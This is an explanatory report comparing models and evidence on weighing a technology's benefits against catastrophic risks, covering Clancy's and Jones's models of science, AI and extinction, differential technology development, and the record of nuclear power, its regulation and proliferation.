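Here n(t) is the population and p is the 98 percent annual probability that the world stays similar enough for past trends to be a guide. Clancy calculates V with and without one year of science and takes the difference. He assumes that the danger begins after 15 years but that the benefits take 74 years to reach the average person. He allows 20 years for a discovery to become a technology and 54 for the technology to spread around the world, whereas an engineered virus would spread in weeks or months.

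The table shows results from Clancy's preferred version of the model, in which gains in life expectancy gradually slow. The figures compare the average dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For example, the 69 in the last column means that the dollar spent on science does 69 times as much good.

| Extra yearly risk of death (d) | Danger | Income | Health | Income and health combined | Total |
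|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 39 | 25 | 5 | 69 |
| 0.0021% (superforecasters) | −1 | 39 | 25 | 5 | 68 |
| 0.0385% (biosecurity experts) | −18 | 39 | 23 | 4 | 48 |
| 0.1315% (break-even) | −61 | 37 | 20 | 4 | 0 |

Clancy derived the two middle risks from a forecasting tournament that included biosecurity experts and superforecasters, generalists with a good record on short-term questions. The break-even risk is roughly equivalent to the worldwide death toll of covid-19 in 2021 recurring every year, and even the experts' figure is less than a third of that. In a simpler version of the model, with steady gains in health, the break-even risk is 0.1545 percent. If the time of perils began next year instead of in 15 years, the break-even risk in that version would fall only to 0.132 percent.

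### What extinction does to Clancy's result

So far the model has treated a pandemic as a loss of lives from which civilisation recovers. To include extinction, Clancy subtracts the chance that one more year of peril ends human history, multiplied by the value of everything that would have come after the present era. In symbols the subtraction is

dₓ × (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p(1 − dₓ)) × V*,

where dₓ is the yearly risk of extinction and V* is the value of that later future. When dₓ is very small, the fraction in the middle is close to 1, so the cost is roughly dₓ × V*.

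In the preferred version of one model, using the experts' risks, a year of science is worth about 2 percent of one year of the world's present wellbeing. The experts' forecasts imply an extinction risk of about 0.023 percent a year. Dividing the gain by that risk gives a break-even of 95 years, so pausing science is better if the future beyond the present era is worth more than 95 years of the world's present wellbeing. The superforecasters' extinction risk is about 0.00016 percent, which raises the break-even to about 19,000 years. The decision therefore depends mainly on the extinction risk and the value of the future, neither of which anyone can measure.

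Clancy gives three reasons why the risk of extinction should not decide whether faster science is worthwhile. He thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than the experts. If the experts are right, he sees a 50 percent chance that the necessary discoveries have already been made, in which case slowing science would give up the benefits without delaying the danger. If they have not been made, he sees a 50 percent chance that faster science would end the time of perils sooner. This leaves a probability of about 6 percent (0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5) that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction.

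Even a 6 percent chance, combined with the experts' estimate of extinction risk, would outweigh the benefits of science if the future were worth more than roughly 2,000 years of present wellbeing. That calculation leaves out the equally likely case in which faster science reduces the risk, and nobody knows how large the reduction would be. Clancy acknowledges the problem but declines to work out an overall answer because he distrusts models so far removed from historical experience.

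His hope that science could shorten the period of danger has some support. Research money in the United States roughly follows the number of deaths from each disease, and about 5 percent of new academic papers published after May 2020 concerned covid-19. But faster research shortens that period only if it brings the defence forward by more than it brings forward the dangerous technology. If the technology is due in 10 years and the defence in 15, bringing both forward by one year leaves the gap at five. If all research ran 10 percent faster, they would arrive after about 9.1 and 13.6 years, and the gap would shrink to about 4.5 years.

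Making science better as well as faster might also help, but the improvement would have to be large. With a 2 percent chance each year that the present era ends, the time of perils lasts about 50 years on average. Starting it a year earlier adds about 2 percent to the total exposure, so better science would have to cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 2 percent to compensate. Clancy estimates that a typical year of science cuts ordinary mortality by only about 0.26 percent.

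Clancy concludes that funders should generally treat faster science and lower risk as separate aims and pay for both, except in fields where the danger is unusually clear, such as gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. This approach is sensible for grants that improve science in general, since their effect on any one danger is small and hard to trace. It offers less guidance on AI, which he left out partly because companies rather than universities drive its progress.

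### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considered AI that makes people much richer but might kill everyone. A society chooses how many years, T, to use the technology. Consumption per person grows at a rate g each year, and the yearly risk of extinction is δ. The society tries to maximise its chance of survival multiplied by the wellbeing of the survivors:

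e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT)),

where c₀ is consumption today and u is the wellbeing that a person gets from a given level of consumption. One more year is worth the risk until

v(c) = g ÷ δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6.

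Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year at a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI then brings a gain of 10 percent of consumption and an expected loss worth 6 percent, so the society should go ahead. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and the society should stop using AI when that ratio reaches ten. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the expected loss would be 12 percent from the start, so the society should never use AI. Jones says he made up both risks for illustration.

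How long v takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number, γ. When γ is 1, wellbeing follows the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling adds the same amount. Consumption must then rise 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent chance of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. Each doubling closes half the remaining distance to a ceiling of 7, and v reaches 10 after consumption rises by only 57 percent. The society uses AI for four and a half years and accepts a 4 percent chance of extinction. When γ is 3, it stops after 2.4 years, having accepted a 2 percent chance of extinction.

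In a second version, society faces the whole risk of extinction at the moment it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption would grow by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people would die each year. The table shows the largest one-time risk worth taking for different benefits.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
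| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

The 7.1 percent figure for infinite consumption is surprisingly low. When γ is 2, unlimited wealth raises wellbeing only from 6 to 7, and ordinary growth would eventually bring much of that gain anyway. Jones finds the results near γ = 1 unappealing because they would justify almost any gamble for enough wealth. Much of the economics literature uses higher values of γ.

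Longer lives justify far more risk than greater wealth does. Their value has no upper limit in the model, and Jones observes that lower mortality and lower extinction risk are measured in the same units. Health also dominates Clancy's simple formula. Clancy values a year of life at only twice a year's income, but using Jones's figure of six would have lowered the break-even risk only from about 0.19 to 0.15 percent. A funder should therefore ask how much of a technology's expected benefit consists of lives saved, and not rely on forecasts of economic growth alone.

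The answer also depends on who would receive the benefits. In Jones's formula with γ = 2, a person with half the average American consumption values a year of life at only two and a half times their own yearly consumption. That person would accept a 2 percent yearly risk in exchange for 10 percent growth, but the average American would refuse that trade. Rich donors may therefore be more cautious than the poorer people whose prospects they affect.

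Jones left out safety spending, which he took up in a later paper, and the option of waiting until AI is safer. A follow-up essay, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added pauses to the model. In August 2025 its author reported an error in the code and found that under some assumptions the best policy does include a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers how to pace AI when the productivity of safety work is uncertain.

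### Funding protection ahead of danger

In Clancy's and Jones's basic models, the choice is between more and less of a technology, but funders can often choose which technologies to advance first. According to *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, a post by Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in his book *Superintelligence* that societies should speed up technologies that reduce risk and slow down those that increase it. Bostrom called this differential technological development.

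*Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of technology that can reduce the risk from another. Safety technologies make the dangerous one less likely to cause harm, as a reliable shutdown system does for a reactor. Defensive technologies limit the damage, as vaccines do in an outbreak. Substitutes provide a similar benefit at less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal.

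The order of arrival can matter even if every technology arrives eventually. In the earlier example, suppose a defence that halves the risk is due five years after the technology. Bringing the defence forward by two years would prevent 25 units of expected harm a year, or 50 in total. Delaying the technology by two years would avoid 100 units of expected harm but forfeit 200 units of benefit. If the benefits were only 10 units a year, the delay would be worth a net 80 units and would be the better use of a grant.

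The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, objects that the original idea considers only risks. Its *Preparing for Launch* (2025) argues that funders should also advance beneficial technologies that markets neglect. It cites a list of medical technologies, including vaccines against malaria and tuberculosis, that could together save about 3.6 million lives a year. The worked example supports this argument, since advancing a technology with large benefits and little danger can be worth more than advancing a weak defence.

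### Can anyone tell the technologies apart?

The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them. He estimated that secrecy would last perhaps five years and that any division of subjects into useful and harmful would break down within ten. The history of AI gives his view some support. Engineers developed powerful graphics chips for video games, and IFP traces the transformer, the design behind most leading AI models, partly to Google's wish to improve its search results. A funder looking for dangerous AI research at the time would probably have overlooked both.

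Von Neumann's forecasts show how hard it is to predict a technology's effects. He foresaw the automation that semiconductors would bring and the danger of climate change, but he also expected cheap nuclear energy and widespread geoengineering, neither of which has arrived.

Clancy replies that even a few years' separation could be valuable if AI is about to transform society, because better defences might arrive in that time. Sandbrink et al. claim only that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. Their main example is low-emission energy, which governments promoted ahead of more polluting alternatives. This is good evidence that policy can change the order in which technologies spread, but weaker evidence that people can foresee a technology's effects, since the harm from fossil fuels was already known.

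IFP recommends watching for early signs instead of relying on long forecasts. Tests of new AI models could reveal a dangerous ability before it becomes widely available, leaving time to stockpile protective equipment or monitor wastewater for new pathogens. Waiting can also save money, since proving mathematically that all the software in critical infrastructure is secure would be extremely expensive today, but better AI might make it affordable.

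A funder can also judge individual projects instead of classifying a whole field. Nobody can say whether biology as a whole will do more harm than good, but cleaner indoor air would reduce infection from many airborne diseases, whatever their origin. The objection is therefore strongest against grants to restrain early research and weakest against broad defences. Many projects, such as AI tools for designing proteins, fall between the two, and a funder may have to accept that their balance of benefit and harm is unknown.

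### Criteria for dual-use technologies

Which kind of grant is likely to work depends on whether a technology's benefits can be separated from its harms. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences and still serve nearly all legitimate customers, so a safety grant can reduce harm with little loss to medicine. When the same knowledge is both useful and dangerous, safety work can do less, and a funder may have to choose between accepting the danger and giving up the benefit. IFP expects separation to depend partly on how quickly defences can be deployed. Software fixes can be installed quickly, but vaccines and air-cleaning equipment may spread more slowly than the worst pandemics, so IFP also favours limiting access to some biological tools.

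Testing a technology before adopting it is more valuable when its harm can't be reversed. Suppose a technology would bring 100 units of benefit a year for 20 years, but has an even chance of also doing 300 units of harm a year. If its users could discover the harm after one year and stop it, adopting the technology immediately would be worth 900 units on average. Waiting a year for a test that showed whether it was harmful would be worth 950. If the harm instead continued for the full 20 years, even after people stopped using the technology, immediate adoption would lose 1,950 units on average, while waiting would still be worth 950. Waiting for the test is therefore better than immediate adoption by 50 units when the harm is reversible and by 2,900 when it isn't. Jones cites a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that reaches a similar conclusion, that it can be best to delay a transformative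 technology whose costs are partly irreversible.

A funder should also ask whether the developer already has reason to pay for safety. Suppose a company worth 1,000 units develops the technology in the first example. In a catastrophe, the world would lose 50,000 units, but the company could lose no more than 1,000. Halving the 0.1 percent yearly risk is worth 25 units a year to the world and at most half a unit to the company, so the company will neglect many measures whose benefits to the world exceed their cost. It has much more reason to fix faults that drive customers away, and a grant for that work may only replace the company's own spending. If the company would have paid for the safety measure three years later anyway, the grant buys three years of protection instead of ten, and its value falls from 250 units to 75.

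Funders should also ask whether a benefit would arrive soon enough without them. IFP asks for projects that "will not be built fast enough by default", whether they would bring a benefit sooner or prevent a harm. A profitable drug may not need a donor, but a vaccine for people who cannot afford it may go unfunded for years.

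## What does the record of nuclear power show about weighing benefits against harms?

Civil nuclear reactors have supplied electricity since the 1950s, long enough for researchers to count many of their benefits and harms. Much of that electricity would otherwise have come from coal and gas. Three accidents dominate the record of harm: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. Death rates for electricity exclude deaths from nuclear weapons.

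### Deaths per unit of electricity

Fossil fuels generate most of the world's electricity, so comparing total deaths would exaggerate their relative danger. Researchers therefore compare deaths per terawatt-hour (TWh) of electricity produced. One TWh is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* counts deaths from air pollution and from accidents along the supply chain. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) used similar rates in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* and gave ranges for the fossil fuels.

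| Deaths per TWh | Our World in Data | Kharecha and Hansen (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 25 | 28.7 (7.2–114) |
| Gas | 3 | 2.8 (0.7–11.2) |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | 0.07 (none given) |

The columns agree on coal and gas because both take their fossil-fuel rates from a 2007 study in *The Lancet* by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. That study covered European power stations, which have strict pollution controls. Our World in Data calculates that worldwide rates could be four to nine times higher.

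The nuclear rates come from different methods. Our World in Data assumed 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, and divided the total by the 96,876 TWh that reactors generated between 1965 and 2021. Kharecha and Hansen used a modelled rate that includes cancers from very small doses of radiation. At that rate, nuclear power would have caused about 4,900 deaths between 1971 and 2009.

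### The disputed toll of Chernobyl

Estimates of deaths from the Chernobyl accident range from dozens to tens of thousands. Kharecha and Hansen cite the United Nations committee on radiation, which conclusively attributed 43 deaths to radiation by 2006. The dead were 28 plant staff and emergency workers and 15 people with thyroid cancer. Our World in Data estimates 433 deaths, including several hundred in the general population, particularly from contaminated milk and food. In 2017 it had put the likely toll in the tens of thousands, in a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Nuclear energy is the safest major energy source* (2017). Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues projected in 2006 that Chernobyl would cause about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065.

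Most of this disagreement concerns people who received very small doses. Under the linear no-threshold model, the added risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. Suppose a large dose raises a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer by 5 percentage points. A thousandth of that dose would raise it by 0.005 points, and if 100 million people received it, 5,000 of them would die as a result. Researchers could not detect those deaths among the roughly 20 million people in such a population who would die of cancer anyway. David Brenner, a radiation researcher at Columbia University, describes the same difficulty in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Texas Public Radio, 2026).

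The dispute over Chernobyl's death toll matters more to the survivors than to the comparison with fossil fuels. If Chernobyl killed 60,000 people, nuclear power's death rate would be about 0.6 per TWh, less than a quarter of the rate for gas. Nuclear accidents would have to have killed about 270,000 people to match the rate for gas, and about 2.4 million to match coal. A 2009 book by Alexey Yablokov and colleagues put Chernobyl's toll near a million, but reviewers criticised it for attributing general differences in mortality to radiation.

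### Deaths that nuclear power prevented

Kharecha and Hansen estimated what would have happened if fossil fuels had generated the electricity that reactors produced between 1971 and 2009. In simplified form, their calculation is

deaths prevented = nuclear output × (fossil death rate − nuclear death rate).

They assumed that coal would have replaced about 95 percent of nuclear output and gas the rest, which gives a difference of about 27 deaths per TWh. Over roughly 67,000 TWh, that comes to 1.84 million deaths prevented. Because the fossil-fuel death rates could be about four times too high or too low, the range runs from a little under half a million to more than 7.5 million. For 2000 to 2009, the estimated average was 76,000 deaths prevented a year, with a range of 19,000 to 300,000.

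The result depends heavily on the assumption that coal would have replaced nuclear power. If gas had replaced all the nuclear output, the estimate of prevented deaths would fall to about 180,000. In defence of their assumption, Kharecha and Hansen argue that coal stations resembled nuclear ones in size, running hours and total production costs. This is plausible for stations ordered in the 1970s. In their *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* (2013), they denied a critic's charge that they had assumed nuclear power was the only major alternative to fossil fuels.

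For 2010 to 2050, the same method gives a further 420,000 to 7.04 million deaths prevented, but Kharecha and Hansen call these upper limits because renewable energy could replace some of the reactors. Our World in Data finds the death rates of nuclear, wind and solar power too close to rank. A reactor therefore prevents many deaths from air pollution if it is built instead of a coal station, but hardly any if it is built instead of a solar farm.

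### What Germany's phase-out cost

After Fukushima, Germany immediately closed almost half of its reactors and set a date for closing the rest. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimate the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from power stations to estimate how each would have run without the closures, and found that coal stations and imports made up most of the lost output.

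Their 2019 working paper gave a higher figure, $12 billion a year, with over 70 percent of it due to mortality. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) put the excess deaths at 1,100. Dividing the mortality cost by that number gives a value of about $7.6 million per death. Halving that value would cut the total by more than $4 billion.

The closures also removed some risk of an accident. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima happened within roughly 15,000 reactor-years worldwide (one reactor running for a year is one reactor-year), or about one accident per 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate, ten German reactors would have a 0.2 percent chance of an accident each year. If an accident cost €200 billion, roughly the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima, the expected loss would be €0.4 billion a year. That is less than a seventh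 of the lowest published estimate of the phase-out's cost. For the phase-out to break even at that estimate, an accident would have to cost €1.5 trillion, or German reactors would have to be over seven times as dangerous as the world average.

Jarvis and colleagues similarly conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to justify the closures. They suggest that behavioural biases played a part. An accident is a single, identifiable event, whereas nobody can tell which deaths from lung or heart disease a particular coal station caused.

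### How regulators tried to define acceptable risk

Engineers had tried to compare such risks systematically since the 1960s. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who had led a company that built reactors, tried to find how much risk society already tolerated. He plotted the deaths per hour of exposure to various activities against their benefit in dollars per person. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones, such as living with electric power. Accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so twice the benefit went with about eight times the risk.

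Starr's method assumes that people have knowingly accepted the dangers they live with. But people may put up with a danger because they cannot afford to avoid it, or because nobody has told them about it. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested the assumption in 1978 by asking people directly about 30 activities and technologies. Respondents thought many existing risks were too high, and they wanted especially strict limits on nuclear power, which they dreaded and found unfamiliar.

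The US government's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated how likely reactor accidents were. Its staff started with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and worked out the chance that each safety system would then fail. For example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, both happen about once in 100,000 years. The study put the chance of a reactor core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. It also estimated that accidents at 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as meteorites were, at roughly once in a million years.

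Multiplying probabilities in this way gives too low an answer if one event causes several failures. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded the backup generators together, and three cores melted. Including those at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, that makes five melted cores in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 3,000 reactor-years. The comparison with the study's estimate is imperfect because the study examined only American designs. An official review in 1978 praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island.

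In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set numerical safety goals. For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk of death from all other accidents, or about five in 10 million a year at the death rates of the time. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes, or about two in a million a year. The commission also proposed a guideline that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years.

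A comparison with coal shows how strict these limits are. If 100,000 people live within ten miles of a reactor, the cancer limit allows 0.2 deaths a year among them. A coal station with the same output as a large reactor, about 8 TWh a year, would kill about 200 people annually, most of them farther away. The NRC also had a qualitative goal that reactors should be no more dangerous to society than competing ways of generating electricity, but its numerical limits don't account for deaths that a reactor prevents elsewhere. They also leave out harms other than death. A plant could meet both limits and still risk an accident like Fukushima, which forced more than 100,000 people from their homes.

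### Why reactors became expensive

Critics of the NRC argue that strict rules and public fear made reactors too costly to build, so power companies burned more coal. Joe Dominguez, head of the reactor operator Constellation, calls regulatory delay the industry's biggest problem, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. If he is right, nuclear power could have prevented many more deaths than the 1.84 million it did.

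The history of costs gives this claim some support. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. American reactors unfinished at the time of the Three Mile Island accident cost far more than those completed before it, and builders had to redo work to meet new safety requirements. Delay also raises costs because interest accumulates. If a company spends $10 billion evenly during construction and pays 8 percent interest, the reactor costs about $12 billion if it takes five years and about $15 billion if it takes ten.

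But American costs had been rising steeply since the late 1960s, and companies began cancelling orders in the mid-1970s as demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. Costs rose more slowly in France, which had a single state-owned utility and a stable regulator. They fell in South Korea as companies repeatedly built similar reactors. Critics of the 2016 study object that it left out interest and relied on unaudited Korean figures, so the size of the South Korean decline is uncertain.

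Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) broke down the cost of building American nuclear plants by component. Between 1976 and 1987, more than half of the increase came from "soft" costs such as engineering services and labour supervision. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulations explained only part of the rise. In recent projects, workers completed as little as a thirteenth of the work per hour that the industry had expected. Later plants of a given design cost more than the first, whereas in manufacturing, costs usually fall as more units are built.

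Design changes help explain why experience did not lower costs. Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel (2015) compared French and American reactors and found that costs fell when the same firm built the same model again, while innovation in design raised them. A new design and the industry's lost skill both caused problems for the two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia. Construction began with an incomplete design, and contractors had to repair faulty work. The NRC licensed the reactors in 2012, but they entered service only in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion, about twice the original budget.

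These causes overlap, since a new safety rule can force a design change that leaves workers idle while they wait for drawings. No study has cleanly separated the effect of regulation from that of the other causes. The evidence suggests that regulation was one substantial cause in the United States, and that removing it would not by itself make reactors cheap.

### The American overhaul since May 2025

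The US government has acted on the opposite view. On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), which blames the commission for protecting Americans from remote risks while ignoring the drawbacks of doing so. It points out that other sources of energy also carry risks, such as pollution. The order directs the commission to consider the benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and to finish rewriting its regulations by 23 November 2026.

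The NRC met that deadline only in part. In March 2026 it approved Part 53, an optional new route for licensing reactors. Estimates of accident probability are central to this route, and applicants propose their own measures of risk (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). In October the commission finalised a rule that lets companies reuse test data from reactors authorised by the Departments of Energy and Defense (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*). A rule that sets strict deadlines for licensing hearings followed on 3 November (The National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

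Several of the largest changes were still due after the deadline. A schedule from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), an advocacy group for advanced reactors, put the final rules on reactor licensing and radiation protection in late December and the security rule in January 2027. The group's September update listed the rule on environmental reviews for February 2027.

The radiation proposal also departs from the order. Trump had called the linear no-threshold model flawed. The NRC kept the model because it concluded that the evidence did not support a dose below which radiation is safe, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). But it proposed to drop the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are already below the legal limits. Ho Nieh, the commission's chairman, compared this requirement to a law requiring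 motorists to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable below the speed limit. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, replied that dropping it would remove companies' incentive to maintain practices that protect workers and the public.

Both have a point. The word "reasonably" gives designers no fixed target, and a regulator can keep asking for more. But if the linear model is correct, reducing a dose that is already legal still prevents some cancers, and is worth doing whenever it costs less than those cancers would. Setting a fixed monetary value per unit of dose avoided would make the requirement predictable without abandoning it.

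The commission has become faster. POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) lists a construction permit for an advanced reactor in Wyoming and licence renewals for 18 existing reactors. But the NRC has also lost senior staff, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. Another rule, due to take effect in February 2027 unless it draws significant objections, would limit reviews by the commission's independent safety advisers. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the NRC estimates total savings of $16.1 million. That is about 0.05 percent of what the two Vogtle reactors cost. No company has yet completed a reactor under the new rules, so there is no evidence that they lower construction costs.

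### The link between power stations and weapons

A nuclear power station cannot explode like a nuclear bomb, and a country that runs one on imported fuel has no ready supply of bomb material. The danger of proliferation comes mainly from two other stages of the fuel cycle, enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 percent in natural uranium to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors. Weapons usually need about 90 percent, which the same kind of plant can produce. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel, and a country can use that plutonium in new fuel or in bombs.

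Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections in return for access to civil nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare a country's records with the material on site, and use seals and cameras to detect diversion. These safeguards give warning of a violation but cannot stop one, and a country can leave the treaty, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

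Researchers disagree about how much civil nuclear programmes have added to the danger of weapons proliferation. Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) found that countries which received peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He argued that these programmes make a bomb technically easier to build, but also make a secret effort easier to detect and sanctions more costly. The findings may differ partly because Fuhrmann counted assistance, which can include research reactors and training as well as power stations, while Miller counted power programmes.

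American lawmakers are now loosening controls on both sensitive stages. In November 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let companies start building enrichment plants before they have a final licence, according to *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (Keith, 2026). Another bill would exempt some reprocessing equipment from the legal definition of a production facility if it does not separate plutonium from other heavy elements.

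### Disasters too rare to appear in the record

Kharecha and Hansen left weapons proliferation out of their estimate because the uncertainty was too large to quantify. Reactors prevented about 76,000 deaths a year between 2000 and 2009. The expected deaths from proliferation would cancel that benefit if civil programmes raised the yearly chance of a nuclear war that killed 100 million people by 0.076 percentage points. With the lowest estimate of deaths prevented, 19,000 a year, an increase of 0.019 points would be enough.

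The historical record is too short to rule out an increase that small. If an event has a constant yearly probability and has not happened in N years, the record excludes, with 95 percent confidence, only probabilities above about 3 ÷ N. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for roughly 80 years, which excludes only yearly risks above about 4 percent. Excluding a risk of 0.076 percent would take almost 4,000 years without a nuclear war, and even then nobody would know how much of the risk came from civil programmes.

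The same rule is more reassuring about reactor accidents. In 15,000 reactor-years, no accident has clearly killed 100,000 people, which excludes a probability of such an accident above about one in 5,000 per reactor-year. Even at that limit, 440 reactors would cause 8,800 expected deaths a year, less than half the lowest estimate of deaths prevented. The risk of accidents is therefore fairly unlikely to overturn the case for nuclear power over coal, at least when measured in deaths, but the case still depends on a judgement about weapons.

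## Do the lessons of nuclear power apply to biotechnology and AI?

People who write about AI and biotechnology commonly draw four lessons from nuclear power. One is that too much caution deprives people of a technology's benefits. Critics of American nuclear regulation argue this about reactors, and US Vice President J. D. Vance argued it about AI in Paris in February 2025, when he warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". The physicist Alexander Glaser quotes the speech in his 2025 lecture on dual-use technology, *Scientists, Engineers, and the Challenges of Technologies That Impact Everyone*. A funder who accepted this lesson would avoid funding efforts to restrain a technology and might fund efforts to speed up its development.

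Another lesson is that one disaster can end an industry, so spending on safety also protects the technology's benefits. Germany, for example, closed its reactors after Fukushima. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) argues that common safeguards in the 1950s helped win public support for nuclear energy and gave the industry confidence, and that they could do the same for AI. On this view, even a funder who cares only about a technology's benefits should make safety grants.

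Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly by tracking uranium and plutonium, which suggests that controlling a scarce material can separate civil from military uses of a technology. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) among the strongest precedents for enforceable rules on AI. This lesson favours grants for research on how to track any equivalent input to biotechnology or AI.

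Finally, many people conclude that safety bodies should exist before a technology spreads. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, argue that the world has governed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. A funder who agreed would pay for the staff and methods of safety bodies now, without waiting for an accident.

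The table compares nuclear reactors with gene synthesis, which makes DNA to order from a digital sequence, and with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

| | Reactors | Gene synthesis | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium | None comparable | Advanced chips |
| Spread of harm from one accident | Regional, weaker with distance | Worldwide, if a pathogen passes between people | Worldwide, if a system spreads through computer networks |
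| Who can build it | States and large companies | Many laboratories and companies | A few companies, though others can copy the result |
| Does it improve itself? | No | No, though pathogens evolve | Possibly, if AI takes over AI research |

### Research on the AI-nuclear analogy

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. She selected them from searches of two academic databases, a preprint server and the web, and sorted them by subject: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation.

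Many of the works discussed an "IAEA for AI", and most of those stressed its limits. Inspectors can weigh uranium but would struggle to monitor software that changes every few months. Private companies lead AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. Countries also lack the shared sense of danger that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. The works on domestic regulation were more optimistic. Some recommended requiring AI companies, like reactor operators, to show that their risks are below a set limit before they proceed.

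Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful despite the differences, because scholars often use it for purposes that don't require a close match. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence. Others study failures, or cite the 1940s proposals for international control as evidence that governments can take radical ideas seriously. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so her review can't show how many experts reject the comparison altogether. She also didn't test whether any of the recommendations would work.

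### Caution costs more where the worst case is limited

The case against excessive nuclear caution rests on the comparison with coal, whose death toll researchers can estimate. They can make a similar estimate in medicine, since delaying a vaccine leaves people exposed to a disease whose toll is already known. Delaying AI also does harm, for example by postponing new drugs and slowing economic growth, but nobody has measured that harm in this way.

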